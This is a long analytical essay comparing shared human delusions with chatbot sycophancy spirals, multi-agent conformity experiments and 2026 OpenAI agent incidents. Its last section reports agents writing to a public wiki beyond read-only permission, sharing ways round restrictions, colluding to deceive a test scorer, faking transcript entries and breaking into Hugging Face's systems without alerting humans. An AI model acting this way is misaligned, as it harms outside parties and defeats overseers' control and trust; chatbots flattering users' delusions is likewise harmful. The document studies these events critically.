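In 1877, the French doctors Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described a kind of delusion that spreads from one person to another, calling it *folie à deux*, or madness of two. One person is ill and develops a delusion, and the other, often a close relative who sees few other people, adopts it. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, note that neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11 keeps it as a separate category.

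Alexander explains the second partner the same way he explains the Lenin hoax. If other people keep us in touch with reality, someone with only one companion may adopt that companion's delusion without being ill. He would therefore expect the second partner to have fewer hallucinations and less disorganised speech, and to produce few new delusions. He also writes that separating the two usually cures her, but he cites no clinical study. Published cases are a poor guide to how often separation works, because doctors may be more inclined to write up a striking recovery.

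QAnon only partly resembles *folie à deux*. Some followers cut themselves off from sceptical friends and relatives and talked mostly to fellow believers. But nobody has shown that Q was ill, and Kuryokhin's hoax suggests that a joker or a fraud could equally have started such a belief. Q's posts were also short and cryptic, so followers interpreted them together and added their own ideas, whereas in *folie à deux* most of the delusion comes from one partner.

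It is hard to separate millions of people from the source of a belief, but something like this happened in January 2021. Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts that shared QAnon material, and on January 20, the day many followers expected mass arrests, Joe Biden became president as planned. If contact with the source had been sustaining the belief, the number of believers should have fallen, yet four months later the share of self-described believers was no lower than in 2019. This test is rough because many followers had moved to other sites, and belief may have risen in 2020 and fallen back before the second survey.

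### Chatbots that agree

Since 2025, psychiatrists have been using *folie à deux* to describe a person and a chatbot. Newspapers had reported on people who became convinced, after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that they had made a great scientific discovery or woken a conscious machine, and had called this "AI psychosis". Nielsen and Osler object that the term "AI psychosis" groups together different conditions and some fairly ordinary behaviour.

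Alexander tried to estimate how common it is by asking his readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it. He didn't announce the subject beforehand, to avoid attracting people with a story to tell. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. He assumed each had about 150 close contacts, which makes 623,400 people and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year. As a check, he also asked how many of their contacts had an identical twin or were called Michael, and both results came within 0.1 percentage points of the known rates.

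The check is clever, but respondents are much more likely to know a friend's name than his delusions. If they would have noticed the signs in only 30 of their 150 contacts, the same 77 cases would imply a rate of about 1 in 1,600. The readers of one blog are also an unusual group, as Alexander admits. His figure also combines very different cases. Of the 60 he could classify, 19 people already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other risk factors, and 16 had only become rather odd. Only six seemed to have become psychotic with no known warning signs, and from these he estimates a strict rate of 1 in 100,000. That estimate depends on six second-hand descriptions, and "no known warning signs" means only that the respondent didn't mention any.

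Medical records show a similar pattern in who is affected. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 psychiatric patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose psychosis had apparently become worse through using a chatbot, or about 1 in 7,700. This rate is close to Alexander's figure, but it covers only people already in mental health care, over more than three years, and omits patients whose clinicians did not record the chatbot use. The chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and had apparently set off new symptoms in a healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode.

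Bergson and colleagues also had a category for harmful stories that the user and the chatbot developed together over repeated exchanges. This is the closest match to a shared delusion, and they put none of the 28 patients in it. But a doctor's notes may not show how a story developed. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations themselves in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. These people came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers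 left out conversations without signs of delusion, so we can't infer from these figures what happens to a typical user.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots and their users strengthen each other's false beliefs. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbots learn to agree. For example, a frightened user says that his colleagues are plotting against him, the chatbot treats this as plausible, and the user returns more convinced. In 300 simulated conversations about an incident at work, paranoia in either the user or the chatbot increased paranoia in the other. But copies of the same language model played both roles, so the experiment shows how that model responds to paranoia and provides very little evidence about how people do.

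This can happen even to a user who reasons well. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which the user revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and can still become confident of something false if the chatbot is biased towards agreeing with her. As a simplified example, suppose she gives an idea a 10 per cent chance of being true, and thinks a supportive reply is twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Five supportive replies raise her estimate to 78 per cent. If the chatbot would have supported her whether or not the idea was true, those replies gave her no evidence for it. She has counted agreement with her own opinion as independent evidence, much as people in an information cascade may count copied choices.

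The user and chatbot together therefore fail in a way that we could miss by examining either alone. Michael First made the same argument about violent marriages, and the same objection applies here. If most affected users were already ill or becoming ill, as the records from Tennessee suggest, the chatbot may only bring out a weakness in the user. Nielsen and Osler accept the comparison with *folie à deux* only as a figure of speech. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and it usually gets the strange idea from the user.

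They are more worried that a chatbot can make a private world feel like a shared one. Alexander raises a related puzzle about the exemption when he asks what we should say if a thousand believers turn out to be one person and 999 copies of ChatGPT. The exemption makes sense when someone could have learned the belief from other people. Copies that repeat what the user has told them are not a subculture.

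### How such beliefs end

A deluded person, a pair who share a delusion and a movement can all resist correction. Different things sustain the belief in each case, so what should end it also differs.

| Who holds the belief | What keeps it going | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| One deluded person | Something in that person | Treatment or natural recovery, whatever other people think |
| The second partner in *folie à deux* | The ill partner's influence | Separation |
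| A user with a chatbot | Agreement that the user mistakes for evidence | Less use, or a chatbot that disagrees, unless the user is also ill |
| A movement | Other believers, and newcomers who replace those who leave | Members leaving faster than others join |

These predictions are hard to test separately in practice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He spent hours every day with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip his medication. His doctors borrowed from the treatment of shared delusions. They avoided arguing about whether Noah was right, restricted his use of it and found him an in-person support group. His conviction weakened over about three months, but his doctors had also switched him from tablets to long-acting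 injections, so we can't tell how much separating him from Noah helped.

The ICD-11 defines delusional disorder as lasting at least three months, and it usually lasts much longer. Shared beliefs have no typical duration. In 1954, hundreds of people in Seattle became convinced that fallout from a secret nuclear test had damaged their car windscreens, and the scare was over within days. QAnon had lasted more than three years when its followers expected the mass arrests.

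A movement's support can also hold steady while many of its members change their minds. Suppose that a fifth of QAnon's believers lose faith every year and the same number of new people join. Surveys would find that a steady 5 per cent of respondents believed, despite every failed prediction, although only a third of the original believers would be left after five years. Many of the newcomers would never have heard that Q once promised the arrest of Hillary Clinton. The surveys of 2019 and 2021 can't distinguish this from a fixed group of believers who can't be persuaded. Researchers would have to interview the same believers each year, as a doctor does with a patient, to tell the difference.

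## What experiments on populations of language models find

Experimenters can easily rerun a group of AI agents to see whether it reaches the same result, which nobody can do with the people who came to believe in QAnon. They can record what an agent chooses on its own, put copies of it in a group, and restart the group a thousand times from the same position. They have found groups that settle on choices their members did not favour when asked alone.

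### How interaction changes a preference

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play a naming game. In each round, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five games and an instruction to collect as many points as it can. The prompt doesn't include the number of other agents or any instruction to reach agreement across the whole group.

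The experimenters used groups of copies of a single model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. They tested eleven pairs of words that tend to bring out bias, such as "man" and "woman" or "straight" and "gay". To measure an agent's individual bias, they gave it an empty record and noted how likely it was to choose each word. To measure the group's bias, they counted how many of 1,000 runs ended in agreement on each word.

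Querying a language model for every move in a group of 10,000 would be very expensive. With two words and a memory of five games, however, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, so the experimenters noted the model's probabilities for each record once and used them to simulate the groups. The simulations closely matched games with live models in the cases they compared.

In groups of 24, interaction changed the members' preferences in three ways. It strengthened existing preferences, so that agents leaning towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their lean would suggest. It created preferences where agents had none, as with "African" over "White". It also reversed some preferences, as with Llama agents, which favoured "straight" over "gay" on their own but "gay" in groups of six or more. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions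 and collective bias in LLM populations*, had already found that groups could develop a strong bias, but the reversals were new.

A simple invented rule can produce a reversal. Suppose that agents with an empty record say A 60 per cent of the time. An agent that says A and hears B always switches to B, while an agent that says B and hears A switches only half the time. When the two meet, they either swap words or both end up with B, so the number of agents using A never rises. The group can settle on A only if every agent starts with it, which happens 36 per cent of the time in a pair and 0.6 per cent of the time in a group of ten. An agent's first choice can therefore be a poor guide to the group, because the outcome also depends on how agents respond to disagreement, which a test with an empty record does not measure.

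Group size mattered a great deal. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African" on their own, but their groups were not:

| Number of GPT-4o agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to one another decides the outcome every time. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Someone who tested ten agents could therefore see only a mild tendency toward a result that is certain in larger groups. The direction was also hard to guess, because agents from all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of QwQ and Phi agents settled on "her"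 and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", but they mean only that the group's choice did not match its members' preferences. They do not claim that the group departed from human values. The agents' task was to match their partners, and neither of the words they chose between was the correct one. In nearly all cases they learned to match. Nothing malfunctioned, so these groups were not disordered on any account that requires a dysfunction.

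The results also don't require a group mind. The simulations used only each agent's probabilities in 1,365 situations, and these were enough to produce every reversal. Testing an agent with an empty record covers only one of those situations. The groups surprised their testers because the individual agents had not been fully tested, which is a different problem from the one Butler had in mind. It is still a practical problem, because most agents in use have far more than 1,365 possible histories and nobody can check them all.

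### Measuring the pull of the majority

Agents in the naming game learn about the group one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; revised and published in *Science Advances* in 2026) instead showed each agent a list of all the other agents' opinions. The opinions were meaningless letters, which the experimenters kept swapping to cancel out any bias toward one letter. The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the list and asked it to choose an opinion to support. The agent had no memory and did not see its own previous opinion.

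The chance that an agent picks the first opinion roughly follows the formula

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead, so a split of 60 to 40 gives *m* = 0.2, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses between the two opinions at random. Faced with a 60–40 split, an agent joins the majority 55 per cent of the time when β is 0.5, 60 per cent when it is 1, and 77 per cent when it is 3. A small majority therefore tends to shrink when β is below 1 and to grow when it is above 1. Complete agreement needs a larger β, about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

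Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest, though this does not imply any other similarity between agents and atoms. With the formula, one number, measured by showing many lists to individual agents, is enough to forecast what a group will do.

The majority force varied widely between models. Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the force also weakened as the group grew, which gives each model a size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely:

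| Model | Approximate largest group that reliably agrees |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 |

Among these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, those with better scores on a general knowledge test could agree in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues compare these group sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because choosing between two letters doesn't require relationships.

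It is also unclear why large groups fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses the result and attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognise a large majority in a list of any length, but they have trouble noticing a narrow one in a long list. On this explanation, agents in a large group are as ready to conform as those in a small one, but they misjudge which side is ahead. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, which counts against this explanation. An experimenter could test it by printing the totals above the list. If perception is the problem, large groups should then agree much more often.

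Agreement is also harder when there are more than two options. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked agents to settle on a common number when none of them cared which. Even without saboteurs, the groups often failed, and larger groups failed more. When they failed, they usually ran out of time or stopped making progress, and they seldom agreed on a corrupted value. Warnings about conformity do not cover this kind of failure, though a group that cannot decide may be as useless as one that decides wrongly.

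### How readily agents give in

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can measure conformity by counting errors. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up in which models compared the lengths of lines, a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. The models were always right on their own, but began to give wrong answers when told that other participants had done so. They conformed more often to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" and "chatbots".

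Other experiments found very different rates of conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), twelve models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time on average when the majority had no stated identity, and 17.4 per cent when the majority was identified as AI systems like them, as opposed to humans. In one test in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9 per cent of the time when six other agents agreed, and 32.6 per cent when only three did. A single dissenter made another model, Qwen2-72B, conform more often. A rate found in one task may therefore not hold in another.

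In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the prompt gives each dissenting agent a private belief and the goal of sharing its thoughts "while fitting in". Between 55 and 65 per cent of these agents conformed, with no clear trend across group sizes from 10 to 40. Because the agents were told to fit in, the experiment provides little evidence about what they would do without that instruction.

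### How a group gets stuck

An agent can have a preference of its own and also follow the majority. When the two conflict, the result may depend on where the group started. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. They added a number *h* for the agent's bias to the earlier formula:

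*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

In one experiment, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they always moved towards self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, almost every run ended with that choice. Runs that started between these two splits could end either way. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", agents running the same model moved to renewable energy whatever the starting split, because the model's bias was too strong for a majority to overcome.

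A small example shows how such a group can get stuck. Imagine 100 agents with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, so that an agent who sees an even split picks option A 60 per cent of the time. If we ignore chance, the formula implies that the group will settle on A if more than 40 agents start with it, and on B if fewer do. Now suppose somebody adds stubborn agents who never change their opinion, and later takes them away:

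| What happens, in order | Stubborn agents | Ordinary agents choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| The group has settled on the option it prefers | None | 99 |
| Stubborn supporters of B join | 29 for B | 3 |
| They leave again | None | 3 |
| Stubborn supporters of A join | 10 for A | 12 |
| One more supporter of A joins | 11 for A | 99 |

The number of stubborn agents at which the group changes sides is a *tipping point*. With 28 supporters of B instead of 29, 83 ordinary agents would still have chosen A. The table also shows *hysteresis*, meaning that a system's state depends on its past as well as its present conditions. With no stubborn agents present, either 99 or 3 ordinary agents choose A, depending on the group's history. A bent ruler that has snapped to one side likewise stays there after we let go.

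The experiments showed the same pattern. When the experimenters added 35 stubborn agents to the 50 Gemma agents debating gender, the group changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. In the debate on energy, 225 stubborn agents shifted the group only while they were present. For some pairs of opinions, stubborn agents numbering less than 10 per cent of the group changed it permanently. A Gemma group could get stuck on the side it did not prefer for more than 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for a small Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

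The experimenters put these groups into bad states, either by starting them with a large majority on the wrong side or by adding stubborn agents to create one. Conformity only kept the agents there, although ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* quotes De Marzo as saying that aligned agents can settle into such states "purely through conformity". The Gemma agents that started from an even split moved in the direction of their bias. The results therefore show that a group can be pushed into a bad state and stay there, but not how often a group will get there unaided. The first finding is worrying enough where an attacker can flood a forum with fake accounts.

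De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it departs from where it would have gone from an even start. They also warn that such groups would deviate from human values, but this follows only if the model's own preference was the good one. By their definition, a group that prefers cats but gets stuck on dogs is misaligned, and so is a group with a harmful bias that somebody pushes towards a harmless view.

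No agent in a stuck group has a fixed belief, though the group may look deluded because it keeps its position after the cause has gone. Each agent reads a new list every time, with no memory of its last answer, and would usually switch at once if given a list with the opposite majority. The position persists only in the list that the agents keep rewriting for one another. The experimenters gave the agents no evidence for or against the options, so we cannot tell whether a good argument would change the group's position, as contrary evidence can break an information cascade.

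In a comparison close to Butler's, De Marzo told Dolan that individual humans are mostly peaceful and reasonable, yet groups of them produce "mobs, panics and wars, and nothing about the individual predicts that." But in his own experiments, he measured β and *h* from the answers of single agents, and these values predicted which groups would get stuck and roughly how many stubborn agents it would take. A tester with only one agent can therefore still look for the danger by showing it invented lists of other agents' opinions.

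### The "collective pathology" studies

Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist at Kyoto University who has treated sex offenders for twenty years, describes groups of AI agents in clinical terms. His patients often learn to say the right things about their crimes without changing how they behave. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment), Fukui (2026) argues that safety instructions can affect AI agents similarly and may even make a group worse, an effect he calls "alignment backfire".

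Each of his simulations places ten agents with invented names, ages and jobs in a residential home under an authority figure. Over fifteen turns, a fixed script introduces sexual themes, forced intimacy, punishment for anyone who resists, and finally enforced silence. Some agents receive an extra instruction to refuse to take part in harm and protect vulnerable people. The instruction is in English even when the agents speak another language.

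Fukui scores each group on a Collective Pathology Index, which combines three counts:

index = *z*(private monologue) + *z*(sexual content) − *z*(protective content)

A *z*-score is a count's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. If a group is one standard deviation above average on monologue, average on sexual content and one below average on protective content, it scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A computer counts text in brackets or between asterisks as private monologue, and uses lists of 30 to 45 keywords in each language to detect sexual and protective content.

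The first study had 150 runs in English and Japanese. As more agents received the protective instruction, the average index fell in English and rose in Japanese:

| Agents with the instruction | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | 1.00 |

Fukui explains the rise by pointing out that about 89 per cent of protective remarks in Japanese, but only 41 per cent in English, were appeals to group harmony such as "let's support each other", which named no wrongdoer and so did not challenge the coercion. This is a plausible worry about what agents might say, but it cannot explain the scores. The instructed Japanese groups made more protective remarks than the others, and every protective remark counts in a group's favour on the index, including appeals to harmony. The rise must therefore have come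 from more sexual words or more text in brackets and asterisks.

A second study, with 1,174 runs in 16 languages, suggests that the earlier result came mainly from the brackets and asterisks. When all the agents received the instruction, the index rose in eight languages and fell in the other eight. Fukui separated the three counts and found that only private monologue differed significantly between the two sets of languages. The biggest rises were in Dutch, Italian and French, so the division does not follow the contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures. Languages and their online writers may differ in how they use brackets and asterisks, and the index cannot distinguish such a habit from withdrawal.

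The agents' decisions give a different picture. When the script called for silence, 52 per cent of Japanese agents refused in groups without the instruction, and 74 per cent did in groups where everybody had it. At the point of forced intimacy, 74 per cent of the fully instructed Japanese agents refused, twice the English rate of 37 per cent. If the instruction was meant to make agents refuse, it worked better in the groups that scored as more pathological. Fukui replies that the Japanese refusals were collective in tone and did not confront anyone in particular. That may matter in group therapy, but someone would have to show that it led to more harm in the simulated home.

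He also reports that in the Japanese groups, the agents told to protect others were the main source of the pathology. When half the agents in a group had this instruction, they scored 0.28 and the rest scored −0.71. The instructed agents also scored higher in the half-and-half English groups, at 0.90 against 0.13, although he says the pattern was the opposite in English. In a third study, he added instructions meant to make agents act as individuals and resist conformity. The agents given these instructions became the main source of both pathology and what he calls dissociation, a gap between saying the right thing and doing it.

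His measure of dissociation also has a problem, because each protective word raises an agent's score even if the agent then does exactly what it promised. The score adds private monologue to protective content and subtracts sexual content. An agent told to protect people will probably use more protective words, so it is not very surprising that dissociation rose with the instruction in 15 of the 16 languages. Finding a gap between what agents say and what they do requires measuring their actions separately.

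For these reasons, the index seems to measure vocabulary and punctuation more than pathology. Fukui compared the keyword counts with a human reading of 200 remarks, and the two agreed well, but this shows only that the program finds the kinds of speech it was designed to find. An agent who says "nobody may force you to have sex" could be counted as producing sexual content, even though it is objecting. In a better test, people who speak the language would read whole transcripts without knowing which agents had the instruction, and judge whether anyone was coerced and whether anyone stopped it.

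In a fourth study of 80 runs, Fukui repeated the comparison on three families of models. The improvement in English appeared in all three, but the backfire in Japanese depended on the model. Because the same researcher used the same index, this was not an independent replication. In his abstract, he describes all four studies as preregistered, but he explains later in the paper that the first was exploratory and that he had not expected its reversal. He has published the conversation logs, so another team could check the main result without running new simulations.

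A companion paper, Fukui (2026), also called *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports 141 runs that varied how messages were censored and 121 that varied how complex the safety instructions were. In seven of eight combinations of model and language, groups scored higher on the pathology index when a filter removed messages secretly than when the agents knew about the filter. Fukui claims that groups of agents and human institutions share a structure, not that agents suffer. This is a reasonable limit, and it means that experiments could support the comparison. But evidence for a shared structure would have to come from how the agents behave under each condition, and the index is too far removed from behaviour to provide it.

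### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, gave most people their first look at a population of AI agents outside a laboratory. People could watch, but only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and others posted about their own consciousness or the end of humanity. To many onlookers, the agents seemed to have gone mad together.

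But each agent had a human owner, who could write its personality and tell it what to post. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, and the site could not check whether a poster was an AI. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Agents left alone visited the site on a regular schedule, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. None of the six viral episodes in the study began with a clearly autonomous agent.

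We don't know what share of the strange posts came from human prompts, and some agents surely elaborated on them without human help. Even those elaborations are weak evidence of collective madness. Language models have learned from human forums and from fiction about rebellious machines, so an agent on a site for machines might write about founding a religion without any influence from the others. To separate the effect of training from that of the group, an experimenter would have to give the same agents the same instructions with and without access to one another's posts, as Flint and De Marzo did with words and opinions.

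## What the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 show

Much of what looked like collective madness on Moltbook may have come from the agents' human owners. In two other incidents in 2026, both at OpenAI, AI agents organised themselves into groups without any human asking them to. In the larger incident, they acted on a mistaken idea for days and broke into another company's systems. If any group of AI agents has gone mad, this one is a good candidate, and the records are detailed enough to compare madness with other descriptions of what happened.

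### Two groups that nobody planned

In May 2026, OpenAI agents with timed research tasks began writing on DseWiki, a German wiki about programming, although they were only supposed to read the web. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions under 3,700 different names. One agent could have used several names, so the number of agents is unknown.

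The posting went on for about two months (Fortune, 2026). The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, made it public in September and soon found similar traces on other obscure websites. The researchers think the agents on those sites were a separate group from the agents involved in the July incident, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

The July incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the *flag*. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

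The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

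### How the July group worked

An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym could not be exploited through the flaw the agent had to use. An agent with one of these tasks could only fail, cheat or give up. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were running alongside it, and left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

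The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the program. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read each agent's transcript, the record of what it had done, and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI did not check transcripts in this way. The agents called an agent that had already seen the flag "poisoned", because they thought its transcript would reveal this.

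They therefore tried to make an illegitimate success look legitimate. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the scorer or alter the transcripts, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its classification, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 cited helping other agents.

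Some agents became coordinators without being appointed. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. This second agent sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. The agents also invented conventions for claiming a job, pausing it or vetoing it. These often worked, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

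Some experiments were likely to end the run of any agent that tried them, so the coordinators had other agents look for volunteers with little budget left. One agent agreed but then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another told the volunteer that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer wrote that its gut was against the experiment but "continuity and fairness" were in favour, and it apparently went ahead.

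A few agents refused. One judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

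### How far to trust the records

OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. At first, OpenAI gave them only a selection of transcripts. On their second visit, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the selection covered a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30 per cent. For the third visit, it provided a larger set that covers a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The agents had inserted false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The entries that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones.

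The larger set contains only agents that had used the message board, so it can show how these agents behaved but not how they differed from the tens of thousands that never joined. OpenAI also said the internal model was no longer available, so the investigators couldn't test how it would behave in a slightly different situation.

Three people could not read all the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, to search and summarise the transcripts. The model made errors, some of which they did not notice for a while, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

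Even a complete transcript would not show for certain why the agents acted as they did, because a language model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions. An agent that wrote about fairness may have acted for some other reason. Here, "believed" means only that the agents stated a claim about the scorer and acted on it.

### A crowd in a disaster

The agents' behaviour seems less strange when compared with research on people in emergencies. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Tomer Simon (2026) compares both incidents with what people do when their usual means of communication fail. Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, has studied how people used social media during events such as the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi. In such emergencies, people move to whatever channel still works, form new groups, make up rules as they go, and make some sacrifice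 to help strangers.

Simon finds most of this pattern in both incidents. For example, when a moderator of the German wiki began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup pages with names that came last in the alphabet. But Simon finds no documented hierarchy or self-sacrifice on the wiki, so those parts of the comparison depend on the July incident alone.

OpenAI had never given the agents a channel, so they had not lost one. Simon also started from the behaviour that investigators had found most striking and then looked for matching terms in disaster research, which made a good fit likely. He accepts that the comparison has to add something to a plain account of agents cooperating on a task. He mainly suggests that agents organise well when they share a pressing task. He contrasts what happened in July with Moltbook, where one study found that most agents never returned to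 their own discussions.

But a shared task is not enough. Simon himself cites Silo-Bench, a set of problems that agents can solve only by combining what each knows. In more than 1,600 runs, the agents exchanged many messages but mostly failed to reach the right joint answer, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest problems. Something else must have helped the July agents, perhaps their training or having days to work on the task.

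Simon's most useful idea is to separate three things that a group can do well or badly:

| What a group can do well | The July group |
|---|---|
| Coordinate | Shared out work and passed on notes, but agents sometimes overwrote one another's work |
| Believe what is true | Corrected some errors, but not its belief about the scorer |
| Stay within its authority | Failed, and many agents wrote that they knew this |

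Calling the group "mad" does not distinguish between these, although improving one need not improve the others. After an agent accidentally posted in another's name, at least 19 agents added digital signatures to a total of 429 messages so that others could check who had written them. Signatures may help a group coordinate, but a signed message can still be false. Simon suggests that signatures might even help a false belief spread, because agents would trust it more.

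Correcting the false belief would not have made the agents honest. If they had known that nobody checked the transcripts, they could have handed in the flags and passed by cheating. Most of them would have lost their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, so the damage would probably have been smaller.

### Why agreement grew and evidence did not

The agents had some reason for their belief about the scorer, because they had read about it in a paper on the test they were taking. They were also right that they were being tested. Their mistake was to become more certain as more agents agreed.

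A group gains evidence when its members have each seen something for themselves. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the scorer reads transcripts, and that a witness is twice as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false. If ten independent witnesses all say so, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent. If the ten have only read the same paper, and the paper is as strong evidence as one witness, the probability should rise to 67 per cent and stay there however many more agents read the paper and agree.

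Simon uses a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman to explain the problem. In this theory, a belief counts as knowledge only if a causal chain connects it to the fact that makes it true. A chain led from the paper to the agents and from one agent to another, but it did not lead back to a real check of the transcripts, because there was none. This differs from an information cascade, in which people ignore their private evidence, because the agents had little or no private evidence on this question.

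They also had trouble getting any. An agent had to stop once it handed in its answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed. The agents tried to find out more by experiment and even recovered part of the command that started the scorer, but they did not learn from this whether the scorer read transcripts.

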